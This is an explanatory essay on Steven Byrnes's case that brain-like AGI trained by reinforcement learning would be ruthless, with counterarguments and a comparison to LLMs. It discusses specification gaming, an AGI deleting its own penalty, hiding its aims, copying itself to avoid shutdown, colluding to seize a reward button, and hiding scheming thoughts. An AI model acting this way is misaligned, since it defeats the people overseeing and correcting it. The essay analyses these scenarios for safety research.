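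In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that living among people would not by itself make an AGI care about them. In his example, anyone watching Ahmed stand in a queue learns that he wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Most people also feel drawn to do what others do, especially those they admire, but Byrnes attributes this to an innate social drive. A system without that drive could understand Ahmed just as well and still have no concern for him.

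### Goodhart's law

Programmers who try to write down what they want usually end up measuring something slightly different. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximize it. A school that needs high test scores, for example, may drill its pupils on the test. In RL the measure is the reward function, and researchers call it "specification gaming" when a system earns reward in a way its programmers did not want.

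In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an RL system learned to collect points by driving in circles while on fire, instead of finishing the race. A graduate student used an evolutionary search to produce a program that played a form of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program won by default by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed.

Researchers have seen this so often in RL systems that few would dispute it. But nobody has proved that every reward function people could write has a harmful loophole. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives a reason to expect loopholes anyway. Developers want an AI that meets its target in clever ways they wouldn't have thought of, and a search that finds those solutions will also find exploits.

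Byrnes agrees with people who say a smart enough AI would understand what its programmers meant, but he doesn't think this would change what it wanted. He imagines aliens who arrive on Earth, explain that they created us, and say they mistakenly left out our desire to eat our children. We would understand what they had intended and still refuse the correction.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes stresses that programmers have to write a reward function in code, not in ordinary language. The code could consult a trained model, such as an LLM that judges the AGI's behavior. But when researchers search for the image that a classifier scores highest, they tend to find bizarre patterns instead of a normal picture. Byrnes expects a capable AGI to find similar flaws in an LLM judge, as a resourceful person would if someone paid her to practice for years. A better judge would be harder to fool, but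 nobody knows whether judges could improve as fast as the systems they judge.

### Goals that differ from the reward

Even a perfect reward function might not produce the intended goals. In the design Byrnes proposes, the system judges a plan by its learned estimate of value, because the reward arrives only after it has acted. Training brings this estimate close to the reward in familiar situations, but the estimate can be wrong in new ones, which an inventive system would often encounter. Researchers call this failure "goal misgeneralization".

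In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an RL system to play *CoinRun*, a game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the system often ignored it and ran to the far right. Going to the coin and going to the far right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which goal the system learned.

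Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because their learned values make them not want to become addicted. Some people even change their own reward function, as when a person with an opioid addiction takes naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. This is good for the person, but an AGI that changed its own reward function would be a problem for a programmer who relied on that function to control it.

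Suppose programmers include a large penalty for injuring someone in an AGI's reward function, and the AGI has never injured anyone. In most forms of model-based RL, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered has no effect on the system's current goals. If the AGI understood its own code, it might delete the penalty as an obstacle to those goals. The penalty could correct the AGI's values only after an injury, so deleting it beforehand would prevent that correction. Learned goals have differed from the reward in existing systems, but this sequence of events is conjecture.

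### Why survival and power are useful

Neither problem would matter much if programmers could always switch the system off and fix it. RL researchers routinely train a system, see what it does, and change the reward function or the training environment if they don't like the result, a process Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". When the boat drives in circles, for example, they can add rewards for passing points along the course. This lets them get impressive results without solving the underlying problem.

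Byrnes expects the loop to fail once a system plans well enough to anticipate the correction. He compares this to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. A system that expected its programmers to shut it down might hide its aims from them or copy itself to other computers. Programmers might see early, clumsy attempts, but he worries that they would train those away, congratulate themselves, and continue.

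Hiding, copying itself and gathering resources would help an AGI achieve many different goals. An AGI that wanted to increase a bank balance and one that wanted to design solar cells would both achieve less if someone switched them off. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence" because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues proved a version of this idea in 2021. A small example shows the reasoning. Suppose an AI can either let someone shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Pick a reward for each of the four outcomes at random. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best plan avoids shutdown with this probability:

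3 outcomes that require staying on ÷ 4 outcomes in total = 75%

With 999 outcomes that require staying on, the probability rises to 99.9%. The theorems extend this to more complicated environments with certain symmetries, where the best behavior under most possible reward functions tends to keep more options open.

The theorems are about perfect planners and the full set of possible reward functions. But programmers don't choose a reward function at random, and a learning algorithm doesn't produce a perfect planner. So the claim that a trained brain-like AGI would seek power is a conjecture, though a plausible one for a system that plans far ahead.

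The argument also depends on what the AGI cares about. Byrnes applies it to preferences about the future, especially weeks or more away, because gaining power takes time to become useful. He calls these "consequentialist" preferences. An AGI that cared only about telling the truth in its next sentence would have little use for money or copies of itself. But he thinks an AGI with no consequentialist preferences would accomplish little, and that a less cautious company would soon build one that had them.

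### Working for a button

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes imagines programmers who connect the reward function to a button on a wall. They let the AGI learn about the world, then press the button a few times while it watches on a video feed. He expects the AGI to want people to press the button after those few presses, much as a person can start wanting a drug after a few doses or a food after one good meal.

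The button's owner could then offer the AGI work. In Byrnes's example, the owner gives the AGI $100,000 to invest. If the owner can eventually withdraw $1 billion, he will spend a year checking for crimes and other tricks and then press the button. Byrnes thinks people could get a huge amount of useful work from the AGI this way, even though it wouldn't care about the owner at all, as long as it can't manipulate the owner or take the button.

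The AGI can earn reward through deception whenever its owner can't detect it. Suppose people ask the AGI for a way to make AI safe, and press the reward button if its plan convinces them. A convincing plan with a hidden flaw would earn the same reward as a sound one. Byrnes considers having a second AGI argue against the plan, but both AGIs would gain from working together to take control of the buttons.

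Using force could get the system even more reward. Byrnes suggests putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of any proposed reward. A system that ruthlessly maximized how often a supervisor pressed "approve" might kidnap the supervisor's children.

Whether taking the button is worth the risk depends on the odds. Suppose honest work would earn the AGI 100 presses before its owner replaced it, control of the button would earn a million, and a failed attempt would earn none. These numbers are only illustrative. If the AGI values every press equally and succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worthwhile when:

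p × 1,000,000 > 100, or p > 0.0001

A chance of just over one in ten thousand would be enough. Guards and locks could keep that chance very low for a while, but it would rise as the AGI became more capable.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a way to change these odds. The AI would work for secret codes instead of button presses, and the first code would be worth 99% of everything it could ever gain. Suppose it has at least a 99% chance of getting that code if it cooperates and at most a 98% chance if it rebels. If missing the code means getting nothing, the two choices are worth:

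Cooperating: at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

Rebelling: at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

Cooperation is only slightly better for the AI than rebellion. Bostrom warned that the AI might not trust people to reward it, which could make rebellion the safer choice. Byrnes says nobody knows how to give a trained system such exact preferences, though he thinks the codes could be slightly more secure than a button.

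Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives a more hopeful view of such motives. It argues that an AI's unintended motives may well take few resources to satisfy, and names reward-seeking as a leading candidate. The AI would have less to gain from overpowering its developers if they satisfied these motives. This could work if the AGI wanted only a limited number of button presses, but would work less well if it also wanted to make certain that nobody could ever take the button away.

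A commenter doubted that the AGI would keep wanting the button, since people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that these people have other drives competing with the addiction, and that programmers could turn off the AGI's other drives first. He doesn't know what the AGI would do after seizing the button. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons. He is more confident that the AGI would want to remove people's power to interfere.

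### The dispute over "The Era of Experience"

Prominent researchers have proposed rewards with similar weaknesses. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI will become superhuman by learning mostly from its own experience. Their agents would learn continually for years and plan with a model of the world, as a brain-like AGI would. Byrnes agrees with their forecast but not with their plan for the agents' motives.

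Silver and Sutton want to replace many human ratings with what they call "grounded" rewards. People who rate an agent's advice before anyone tries it can't reward a good idea they don't recognize. A grounded reward measures what happens afterwards, using signals such as exam results, profits or carbon dioxide levels.

They also want to let users choose an agent's goals. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would calculate rewards from signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user could then report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. A small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of independent learning.

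Byrnes went through these signals looking for ways to exploit them:

| What the agent gets rewarded for | What the user wants | How the agent could score without providing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps recorded by a wearable tracker | Exercise | Attach the tracker to a paint shaker |
| Hours of sleep | Healthy rest | Drug the user |
| Spanish exam results | To learn Spanish | Bribe or threaten the examiner |
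| Positive feedback from the user | Real help | Force the user to give it |
| Signs of happiness | Well-being | Alter people so that they show more of them |

Nobody has seen an agent do these things in a user's home. The examples extrapolate from tricks that RL systems have found in games to agents that can plan and act in the real world.

Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to do it. They write that if people showed concern, the system could change its reward function long before that happened. They compare this to the way humans set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them. They also expect the time needed for real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to slow AI's self-improvement. They acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods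 would leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

Byrnes doubts that the adjustable reward would help. He pictures it as a second, smaller learning system that chooses among many possible reward functions, guided by buttons marked "good" and "bad". If every available reward function is dangerous, choosing among them cleverly doesn't make any of them safe. If the user's feedback is itself the reward, the agent has a motive to control the user. He admits that he may have misunderstood the proposal, which Silver and Sutton describe only briefly.

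Silver and Sutton's plan to correct the reward by trial and error is a form of the debugging loop. It seems likely to work for an agent that can't foresee or prevent a correction. But they predict agents with superhuman abilities, and they don't explain why such an agent wouldn't interfere with corrections. Byrnes has the stronger argument, though he hasn't shown that the gaps in their brief sketch can't be filled.

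One possible fix is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Other researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a related method called MONA. Byrnes agrees that rewarding only short-term results could weaken an agent's motive to seize power, but it would also remove the ability to pursue long-term plans, an ability that Silver and Sutton consider one of the main advantages of their approach.

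### The argument for a ruthless superintelligence

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes makes a broader claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. He expects ASI to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its aims, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies, unless researchers invent new ways to prevent this. He agrees with an imaginary optimist that this is a strange and specific thing to expect, and that it needs an argument in its favor.

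Byrnes argues that an artificial superintelligence that invents new sciences or builds companies over many years can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. He thinks only two explanations are realistic. The AI might have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfill them, as reinforcement learning and planning systems do. Or it might imitate people who already know what to do, as he thinks LLMs mostly do.

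An AI that imitates people can pick up their decency as well as their skill, which is one reason LLMs often follow instructions sensibly. But Byrnes thinks imitation alone can't produce ASI, because it can't take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out. Either LLMs will stop short of ASI and another kind of AI will get there, or developers will change LLMs until they too depend on searching for ways to fulfill desires. He expects the first, but thinks both lead to ruthless AI.

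He calls RL and planning algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they can turn a harmless-sounding goal into a dangerous one. If the programmers reward a system when a person is happy, it may look for the surest way to keep that person happy, even if that means drugging them. If they punish it for lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught, because they can punish only the lies they detect.

Several commenters questioned whether there are only two explanations. One suggested that an LLM could reason for a long time and then train on its best conclusions, or that programmers could combine many LLMs in a larger program. Byrnes replied that mistakes would accumulate in the first case, and that in the second the LLMs would struggle with ideas they had never trained on. He added that if another approach could plausibly reach ASI, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it.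 This is modest evidence, since the claim is about technology nobody has built. The commenters' objection matters less for brain-like AGI, which uses RL and planning by definition.

Byrnes also said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained a model by RL alone, starting from random weights with no human text to imitate, and the model did not turn out ruthless. He would not necessarily change his mind, since he might find some other explanation.

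### Turner's objection

Turner later doubted that his theorems had been worth the thousands of hours he spent on them. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had done the work because of the mistaken idea that RL produces systems that try to maximize reward. He had argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and is not what a trained system aims at. A system trained this way may have learned to like solving puzzles or collecting coins, without any interest in reward itself.

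A critic in the discussion *I was under the impression that PPO was a recently invented algorithm* replied sarcastically that planning systems such as AlphaZero are an exception, and that AGI would surely plan. Turner answered that reward is not the target even in AlphaZero, in his sense of the word. AlphaZero searches for moves that score well on estimates it learned from the results of past games. The two therefore disagree partly about whether to describe this as aiming at reward.

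Byrnes accepts that RL doesn't produce perfect reward maximizers, and his own example of people who avoid addictive drugs supports Turner. But he argues that a system can want something other than reward, want many things at once, or make mistakes, and still have no concern for people. An AGI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. If a system wanted nothing at all, he expects developers would keep working until they had one that could pursue long-term goals.

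The system might also become kind by chance, and reward might then strengthen its kindness. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely with an obvious reward, such as one for making a supervisor smile. The smile comes right before the reward, is easy to recognize, and predicts the reward more reliably than kindness does, so he expects the system to learn to want smiles.

Turner's objection weakens any prediction that an AGI would pursue the exact quantity in its reward function, and it makes the theorems less relevant to trained systems. Byrnes can still argue that the AGI's learned goals would not include concern for people. But no theorem supports that claim, which depends on a guess about which concepts a future learning algorithm would attach value to.

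One commenter on the February post pointed out that a planner judges plans using its own learned concepts, which might include obedience or keeping promises. A long search could find plans that seem obedient only because those concepts are flawed. But to succeed at anything in the real world, an AI needs ways to avoid fooling itself, and the same methods might help it stay obedient. This gives some reason for hope, but only if the AI values obedience in the first place.

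### Why most people are not ruthless

Byrnes himself says that the human brain chooses actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are kind at least some of the time. To show that this kindness isn't only a response to incentives, he imagines a retired nurse alone with her dying daughter in a blizzard, where nobody will ever know how she behaves. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her position would try to comfort their daughter. A commenter agreed that people care about each other but thought this care was usually weaker than other incentives.

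Byrnes concludes that RL can produce kindness if the reward function is right, and he is studying human social drives as a possible model for that function. But he warns that such drives may not be enough, because becoming kind might require growing up in a human body, among humans, at human speed.

He thinks a good upbringing wouldn't replace such drives. Parents can often shape a child's behavior while the child lives at home, but children who move away may adopt habits that suit them better. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left its training environment, so he expects its innate drives and the real world to matter more in the long run than its upbringing.

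Another commenter doubted that kindness depends on any particular brain circuit. The commenter argued that people prefer honest friends and partners and are good at spotting fakes, so evolution favored those who really were honest. Developers could apply similar pressure to AI, with better tools than our ancestors had, since they can inspect a system's internals and test it in many situations. In the commenter's view, sincere cooperation would also be easier than pretense, which takes effort to keep up.

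Byrnes replied that programmers usually write a reward function instead of letting selection find one. He also argued that a ruthless AI could copy anything a kind one did whenever this was useful. He doubted that pretending would take a smart AI much effort, since people easily switch between talking about a television character and the actor who plays them. If developers found scheming inside an AI, training it to stop might only teach it to hide its thoughts better.

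The commenter's case depends on whether honesty tests improve as fast as the AIs they are meant to catch. Byrnes has given reasons to worry that they won't, but no measurements. The same uncertainty affects the hope that laws and markets would keep AGIs cooperative. Byrnes agrees that AGIs would have selfish reasons to cooperate at first, but he expects those reasons to disappear once AGIs could run the world without us.

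### Mixed preferences

Byrnes also concedes that an intelligent system doesn't have to care only about outcomes. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* says that humans have a mix of consequentialist and other preferences. Someone can want to cure a disease and also refuse to lie, even if a lie would speed up the research. People with such mixed preferences still built a civilization. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might have a similar mix, though researchers would have to work out how to produce it.

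The mix might also be unstable. *Foom & Doom 2* discusses an argument that when an AI with mixed preferences reflects on them, the ones about outcomes will override the others. An AI that wanted to cure a disease might come to see its refusal to lie as an obstacle, and plan to remove it. Both kinds of preference can coexist in a human for a lifetime, but humans can't rewrite their own minds as easily as an AGI might. Byrnes considers the arguments for ruthlessness strong, but doesn't think any of them proves it is unavoidable.

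## How it differs from large language models, 2023 to 2026

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it, but he doesn't think most large language models (LLMs) have been ruthless so far. He explains both views by how the two kinds of system learn. This table compares the LLMs of 2026 with a brain-like AGI as Byrnes imagines it:

| | LLM | Brain-like AGI |
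| --- | --- | --- |
| Training signal | The next piece of human text, then ratings of its answers, then rewards for answers that a computer can check | Errors in predicting its own senses, and rewards from a function that programmers write |
| Role of human text | The main source of its behavior | Information about the world, which it uses when that helps |
| Planning | Reasoning written out as text, in patterns that come from human writing and later training | A search through possible plans, guided by a learned estimate of their value |
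| Changes to its weights during use | Usually none | Constant |
| Origin of its motives | Mostly the human writing it imitates | The reward function, together with experience |

The row on human text needs the most explanation, because people also learn from what others say and write.

### Learning from people without copying them

The first stage of LLM training, text prediction, turns observations directly into behavior, because the model learns to produce the kind of text people wrote in its training data. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation" and argues that nothing like it happens in a brain. A person who listens to a speaker learns to predict sounds, but talking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth, and there is no straightforward way to convert the predictions into those commands.

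Byrnes says people imitate each other because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it. A teenager is more likely to start skateboarding if someone he admires does it, and less likely if someone he despises does. An LLM that has only learned to predict text would imitate both skateboarders, without wanting to be like either. People also notice when they don't understand something. If Alice says something puzzling, her friend usually asks what she means rather than starting to repeat the remark in similar situations.

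Byrnes's clearest example is the deaf children who were brought together in Nicaraguan schools in the late 1970s. With nobody to copy, they created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes predicts that an LLM trained on data without a single grammatical sentence would never start producing grammatical language.

A commenter replied that artificial agents have already done something similar. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained groups of simulated agents that had no human language to learn from, and the agents developed a simple code with consistent meanings. But they developed it because their goals required them to communicate, so the experiment supports Byrnes's distinction between copying behavior and working out what achieves a goal.

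Researchers who think much of the mind is innate often cite the sign language as evidence that children's brains are already prepared for grammar. It shows that children do more than copy, but it doesn't show that they do so using a general learning algorithm.

### How much of an LLM's ability is imitation

When an AI does something skillful, Byrnes asks why it produced that particular output, since random outputs would almost never work. For an LLM, he thinks 99% of the explanation is that a human would have written something similar in that situation. For a brain-like AGI, he thinks 99% of the explanation is that the output is part of a plan the AGI wants to carry out, and that it wants this because of its past and present rewards.

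To illustrate the first figure, he guesses how likely an LLM would be to produce a correct answer to a difficult proof question after each stage of training. We can compare the stages by how many times each one doubles the chance of success:

| Stage | Chance of success afterwards | Doublings added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 10^-50 | – |
| Predicting text | 0.1% | 156 |
| Learning from ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
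| RL on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Text prediction accounts for 156 of about 164 doublings, or 95%. This is slightly less than Byrnes's 99%, but it would still be by far the largest contribution.

He calls these numbers guesses, and the result depends heavily on the task. If text prediction raised the chance of finding a new proof only to 10^-30, later training or a long search would have to supply about 98 of the 164 doublings, or 60%. The estimate is most convincing for tasks that resemble things people have already written about. A user might care more about the last two stages, which turn a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts into one that succeeds almost a third of the time.

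Byrnes also says that later training seems to change the weights much less. When developers train a model on ratings of its answers, they often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. RL on checkable tasks uses more computing power, but he believes most of it goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the weights. He concludes that later training mainly makes the model favor some behaviors it has already learned over others. He adds that this could change if companies used enough RL.

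In June 2025 he concluded from this that imitation makes LLMs capable quickly, but that existing human knowledge sets a natural ceiling and it is unclear how to get much further.

### Why imitation would make LLMs fairly well behaved

A model that picks up skills from human writing also picks up human habits. Most people who act kindly in one situation aren't secretly plotting against everyone. If an LLM's kindness comes from the same kind of human behavior, users have some reason to trust it. Byrnes therefore agrees with most safety researchers that it would be strange for a model such as Claude to secretly be a ruthless schemer, at least before companies began using large amounts of RL.

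Another argument for the safety of imitation is that no human has ever gained total control of humanity, so an AI that took over the world and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any person. This is reassuring only to the extent that a system imitates people. LLMs sometimes respond to unusual situations in ways that no person would, and their training text includes fiction about villains.

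Byrnes divides a model's possible behavior into three parts. Some is kind and stays kind, some is kind only until there is an opportunity to betray someone, and the rest is rude or incoherent. Suppose, for illustration, that text prediction produces these in the proportions 30, 1 and 69. Developers then reward kind answers, which removes most of the last group. But they can't distinguish the first two groups by the answers alone, so both grow together and the ratio stays at 30 to 1. The model now seems much nicer, and mostly is, but only because human writing supplied a good ratio to begin with.

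A brain-like AGI wouldn't get that good ratio, because it wouldn't learn its behavior by imitating text. Byrnes thinks people find this hard to accept because their experience is misleading. Almost everyone they know has innate social drives, and the chatbots they use imitate people who have them.

The role of RL differs too. Byrnes describes learning from human ratings as a slight adjustment to an LLM's behavior. If developers apply too much of it, the model produces nonsense that scores well, such as one word repeated many times, and becomes less capable. In a brain-like AGI, RL would have to build all purposeful behavior from scratch, so weak RL would leave the system unable to do much. Byrnes expects strong RL with a badly chosen reward to produce an agent that skillfully pursues something its makers didn't want.

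### Why imitation may not teach an AI to keep learning

In 2026 Byrnes argued that imitation also can't give LLMs the ability to keep learning as people do. In his Breakout example, developers freeze the imitator's weights after it has watched the other program improve, then let it play. Byrnes predicts that it won't keep improving over another ten million moves to the point where it plays far better than the other program ever did.

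The original program improved by changing its weights millions of times, with each change building on earlier ones. The imitator would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes with fixed weights. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by searching through every possible program for the one that matched its data. Real LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network, and can do only what a transformer can compute in practice.

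Byrnes applies this to a group of geniuses sealed in a data center for the equivalent of a hundred years. He expects people in that position would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't think LLMs with fixed weights could do the same, however much text they could take in at once.

Byrnes suggests an experiment to test this. Developers would remove everything related to linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from an LLM's training text. After training the LLM, they would give it linear algebra textbooks to read, without changing its weights, and ask it questions that the books don't directly answer. He strongly predicts that the LLM would fail, but nobody has run the experiment.

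His reason is that a transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps a hundred, and information travels only upward. At the top, the model chooses a token (a word or part of a word), which goes back in at the bottom with the rest of the text. A reader has to understand matrices and how to multiply them before understanding eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks linear algebra takes more of these successive steps than the layers allow, so the textbook would be gibberish to the model each time it read it.

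A commenter objected that the model can write notes to itself. It could work out what a matrix is, write a good explanation, and build the next idea on it. Over 10,000 tokens, a model with a hundred layers could perform up to a million sequential steps. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more textbook for the model to read, and that it still has only one pass through its layers to make sense of them. A human student can understand her notes later because her brain has changed since she wrote them.

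The commenter has a good point, since written reasoning clearly lets LLMs solve problems they can't solve in one pass. But the results computed in a model's top layers can get back to its bottom layers only through the choice of a token. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits of information. This may be enough, because human scientists also pass on their discoveries in words. The commenter agreed that the models of early 2026 would probably fail the linear algebra test, but thought RL could teach later ones to write explanations suited to themselves.

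Some researchers believe they have already trained networks to imitate learning. In one of their experiments, a network watched an RL program learn a task and then learned it faster than the program had. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game boss, and then beating it in five minutes. The second player has learned about the boss rather than how to learn. A better test would stop the demonstration while the first program was still improving and check whether the imitator went on to outperform everything it had seen. A commenter who had cited the experiment conceded that its results didn't show the imitator doing this.

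As a small counterexample, another commenter trained a network to imitate a simple learning algorithm that chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Training covered only 50 choices, but the network continued to learn sensibly up to the hundredth. Networks therefore seem able to imitate simple learning rules. But the experiment was far too small to test Byrnes's claim, which concerns algorithms with vast numbers of adjustable weights.

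Byrnes also acknowledges a limit to his argument. Programmers could write code that keeps updating an LLM's weights while people use it, and the LLM would then learn continually through that code rather than through imitation. He doubts that this would work well enough for a group of LLMs to invent useful new concepts and absorb them into their own weights, but when commenters pressed him, he answered that time would tell.

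### The view that deep learning already works like the cortex

Other researchers think Byrnes exaggerates the difference between LLMs and brains. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, wrote that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Jacob Cannell has argued since 2015 that the cortex is a general learning machine and that deep learning is arriving at the same methods. If they are right, engineers already have most of the brain's learning algorithm and don't need to search the brain for it.

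There is some evidence that artificial neural networks and brains process information in similar ways. Networks that learn to classify photographs develop detectors for edges, as the visual cortex does, and activity inside language models helps researchers predict activity in the brain's language areas. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, quotes the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada, who suggested in August that LLMs and people may converge on some of the same principles of thought.

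One of Byrnes's critics also pointed out that several quite different network designs match transformers but don't clearly beat them. He took this to mean that design matters little and most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that all these designs might share a limitation of the general approach, in which case the cortex could still do better.

Different learning algorithms can produce similar results. Detecting edges might help any good system for analyzing photographs, and any system that predicts language has to represent grammar somehow. People also learn language from far less text than LLMs do. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory of the cortex would let programmers build a simulation that could do everything the cortex does, including founding companies and inventing sciences. He thinks nobody has done this.

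A third position is that LLMs resemble the cortex fairly well but lack the rest of the brain. A commenter who had modeled the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, expected AGI to be an LLM with some of the missing parts added. Such a system would complicate Byrnes's distinction between brain-like AGI and AGI based on today's methods. He classifies systems by how they work, so an LLM with lasting learning, innate drives and a reward-driven planner might count as brain-like.

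### Adding what is missing

A safety researcher who spent 23 years in a laboratory that built neural network models of the brain has defended in detail the plan to add what LLMs lack. In a 2026 research agenda, he estimated a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking over would be an LLM with added abilities. He thinks LLMs mainly need lasting memory, better awareness of their own mistakes, and "executive function", the ability to manage goals and plans over a long task.

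The brain is one model for such a memory. The hippocampus records new experiences quickly and later replays the important ones, so the cortex can absorb them gradually without overwriting too much existing knowledge. An LLM could similarly write notes as it works, and its developers could later train it on the useful ones. The researcher concedes that in 2023 he expected programs that added memory and planning to LLMs to become useful sooner than they did.

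Companies have begun to do some of this. Coding assistants keep files of instructions and lessons between sessions. The company behind the code editor Cursor has used real coding sessions to update its model as often as every five hours. In February 2026, Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small addition to an LLM's weights that stores the document's contents.

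Byrnes called such ideas cool but said they aren't the kind of learning he means, because they give a model new information rather than a new way of thinking. Researchers who favor continual learning also acknowledge that it is often unclear which experiences a model should learn from, and that careless updates can damage skills it already has.

But LLMs may not need to learn as deeply as people do to have an enormous effect. One commenter argued that automating AI research would require much less than reinventing linear algebra, since statistics and machine learning already have well-developed ideas to build on. Byrnes expects LLMs to remain worse than people at inventing a new kind of AI. He also thinks it doesn't matter much for alignment whether people or LLMs invent the first brain-like AGI, because it would be equally hard to make safe.

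Adding these abilities to LLMs would remove some of what makes them easier to trust. Developers test a model before release partly because its weights will stay the same. If it keeps learning afterwards, it may discover options and form ideas that the tests never covered. Byrnes says that even a brain-like AGI with good intentions at one moment becomes a different AGI as it runs. An LLM that learned continually would have the same problem, though imitation might still give it a better starting point.

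### The Riemann hypothesis

People had told Byrnes that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it. In June 2025 he replied that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame, though the proof might turn out to be simple in hindsight. He argued that a simple method for building intelligence could likewise take a long time to find.

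Seventeen months later, an LLM helped prove it. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member had asked a research version of Claude to attempt the problem in August 2026. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day.

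The proof refutes the strongest version of Byrnes's claim about a ceiling. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude could not have copied the answer from human writing. The problem is also hard to dismiss as one chosen for convenience. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that before it was proved, people had named this problem more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

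Byrnes also makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend, which is that LLMs combine existing concepts very well but are poor at inventing and using new ones. Earlier in 2026 he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not been coming up with useful new concepts. Alpöge's letter about the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, has some evidence on both sides. Alpöge says he guided the work toward the right approach by combining two ideas from a simpler problem. After that, Claude made dozens of suggestions that amazed him. The one he describes uses a chain of theta lifts, an established tool in number theory, and he was surprised by how long a chain Claude proposed.

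That looks like an extremely inventive use of known tools, which Byrnes's weaker claim allows. But the boundary between a new combination and a new concept isn't sharp, and by early December mathematicians had only had two weeks to study the proof. One participant in these debates had suggested a clearer test: whether mathematicians begin to find interesting new concepts in LLMs' reasoning and use them in their own theories. That would surprise and alarm him.

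The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, doubts that the result will carry over to other kinds of work. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) says that Claude could not have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance, and that nobody had yet reported new techniques or concepts from it. He also says that the proof relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over many years, and there is nothing comparable in medicine or business.

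His point about guidance is fair, and it matters for Byrnes's definition of AGI, which requires a system to manage a whole project by itself. The point about new techniques is weaker, since Alpöge describes new ideas in the letter and credits several to Claude. Byrnes had made a similar argument about Lean when discussing an earlier system. He noted that it used Lean to check its proofs, while people did mathematics for thousands of years without such a program. Lean made it possible to trust the final proof, but Alpöge doesn't say in the letter how much it helped Claude find the main ideas.

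Based on the same fact, Yudkowsky instead expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including some of the work of improving AI. This seems more relevant to safety than whether the methods would help a doctor. Programmers can test many changes to AI automatically, but judging whether a new approach is promising may take much longer.

Other commentators disagreed about how much the proof means. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember it as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken them at perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof should give people insight and that AI proofs have not. Their objection concerns the proof's value to mathematicians, so it has little bearing on what Claude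 can do. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has checked a 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length, which may be easier to learn from.

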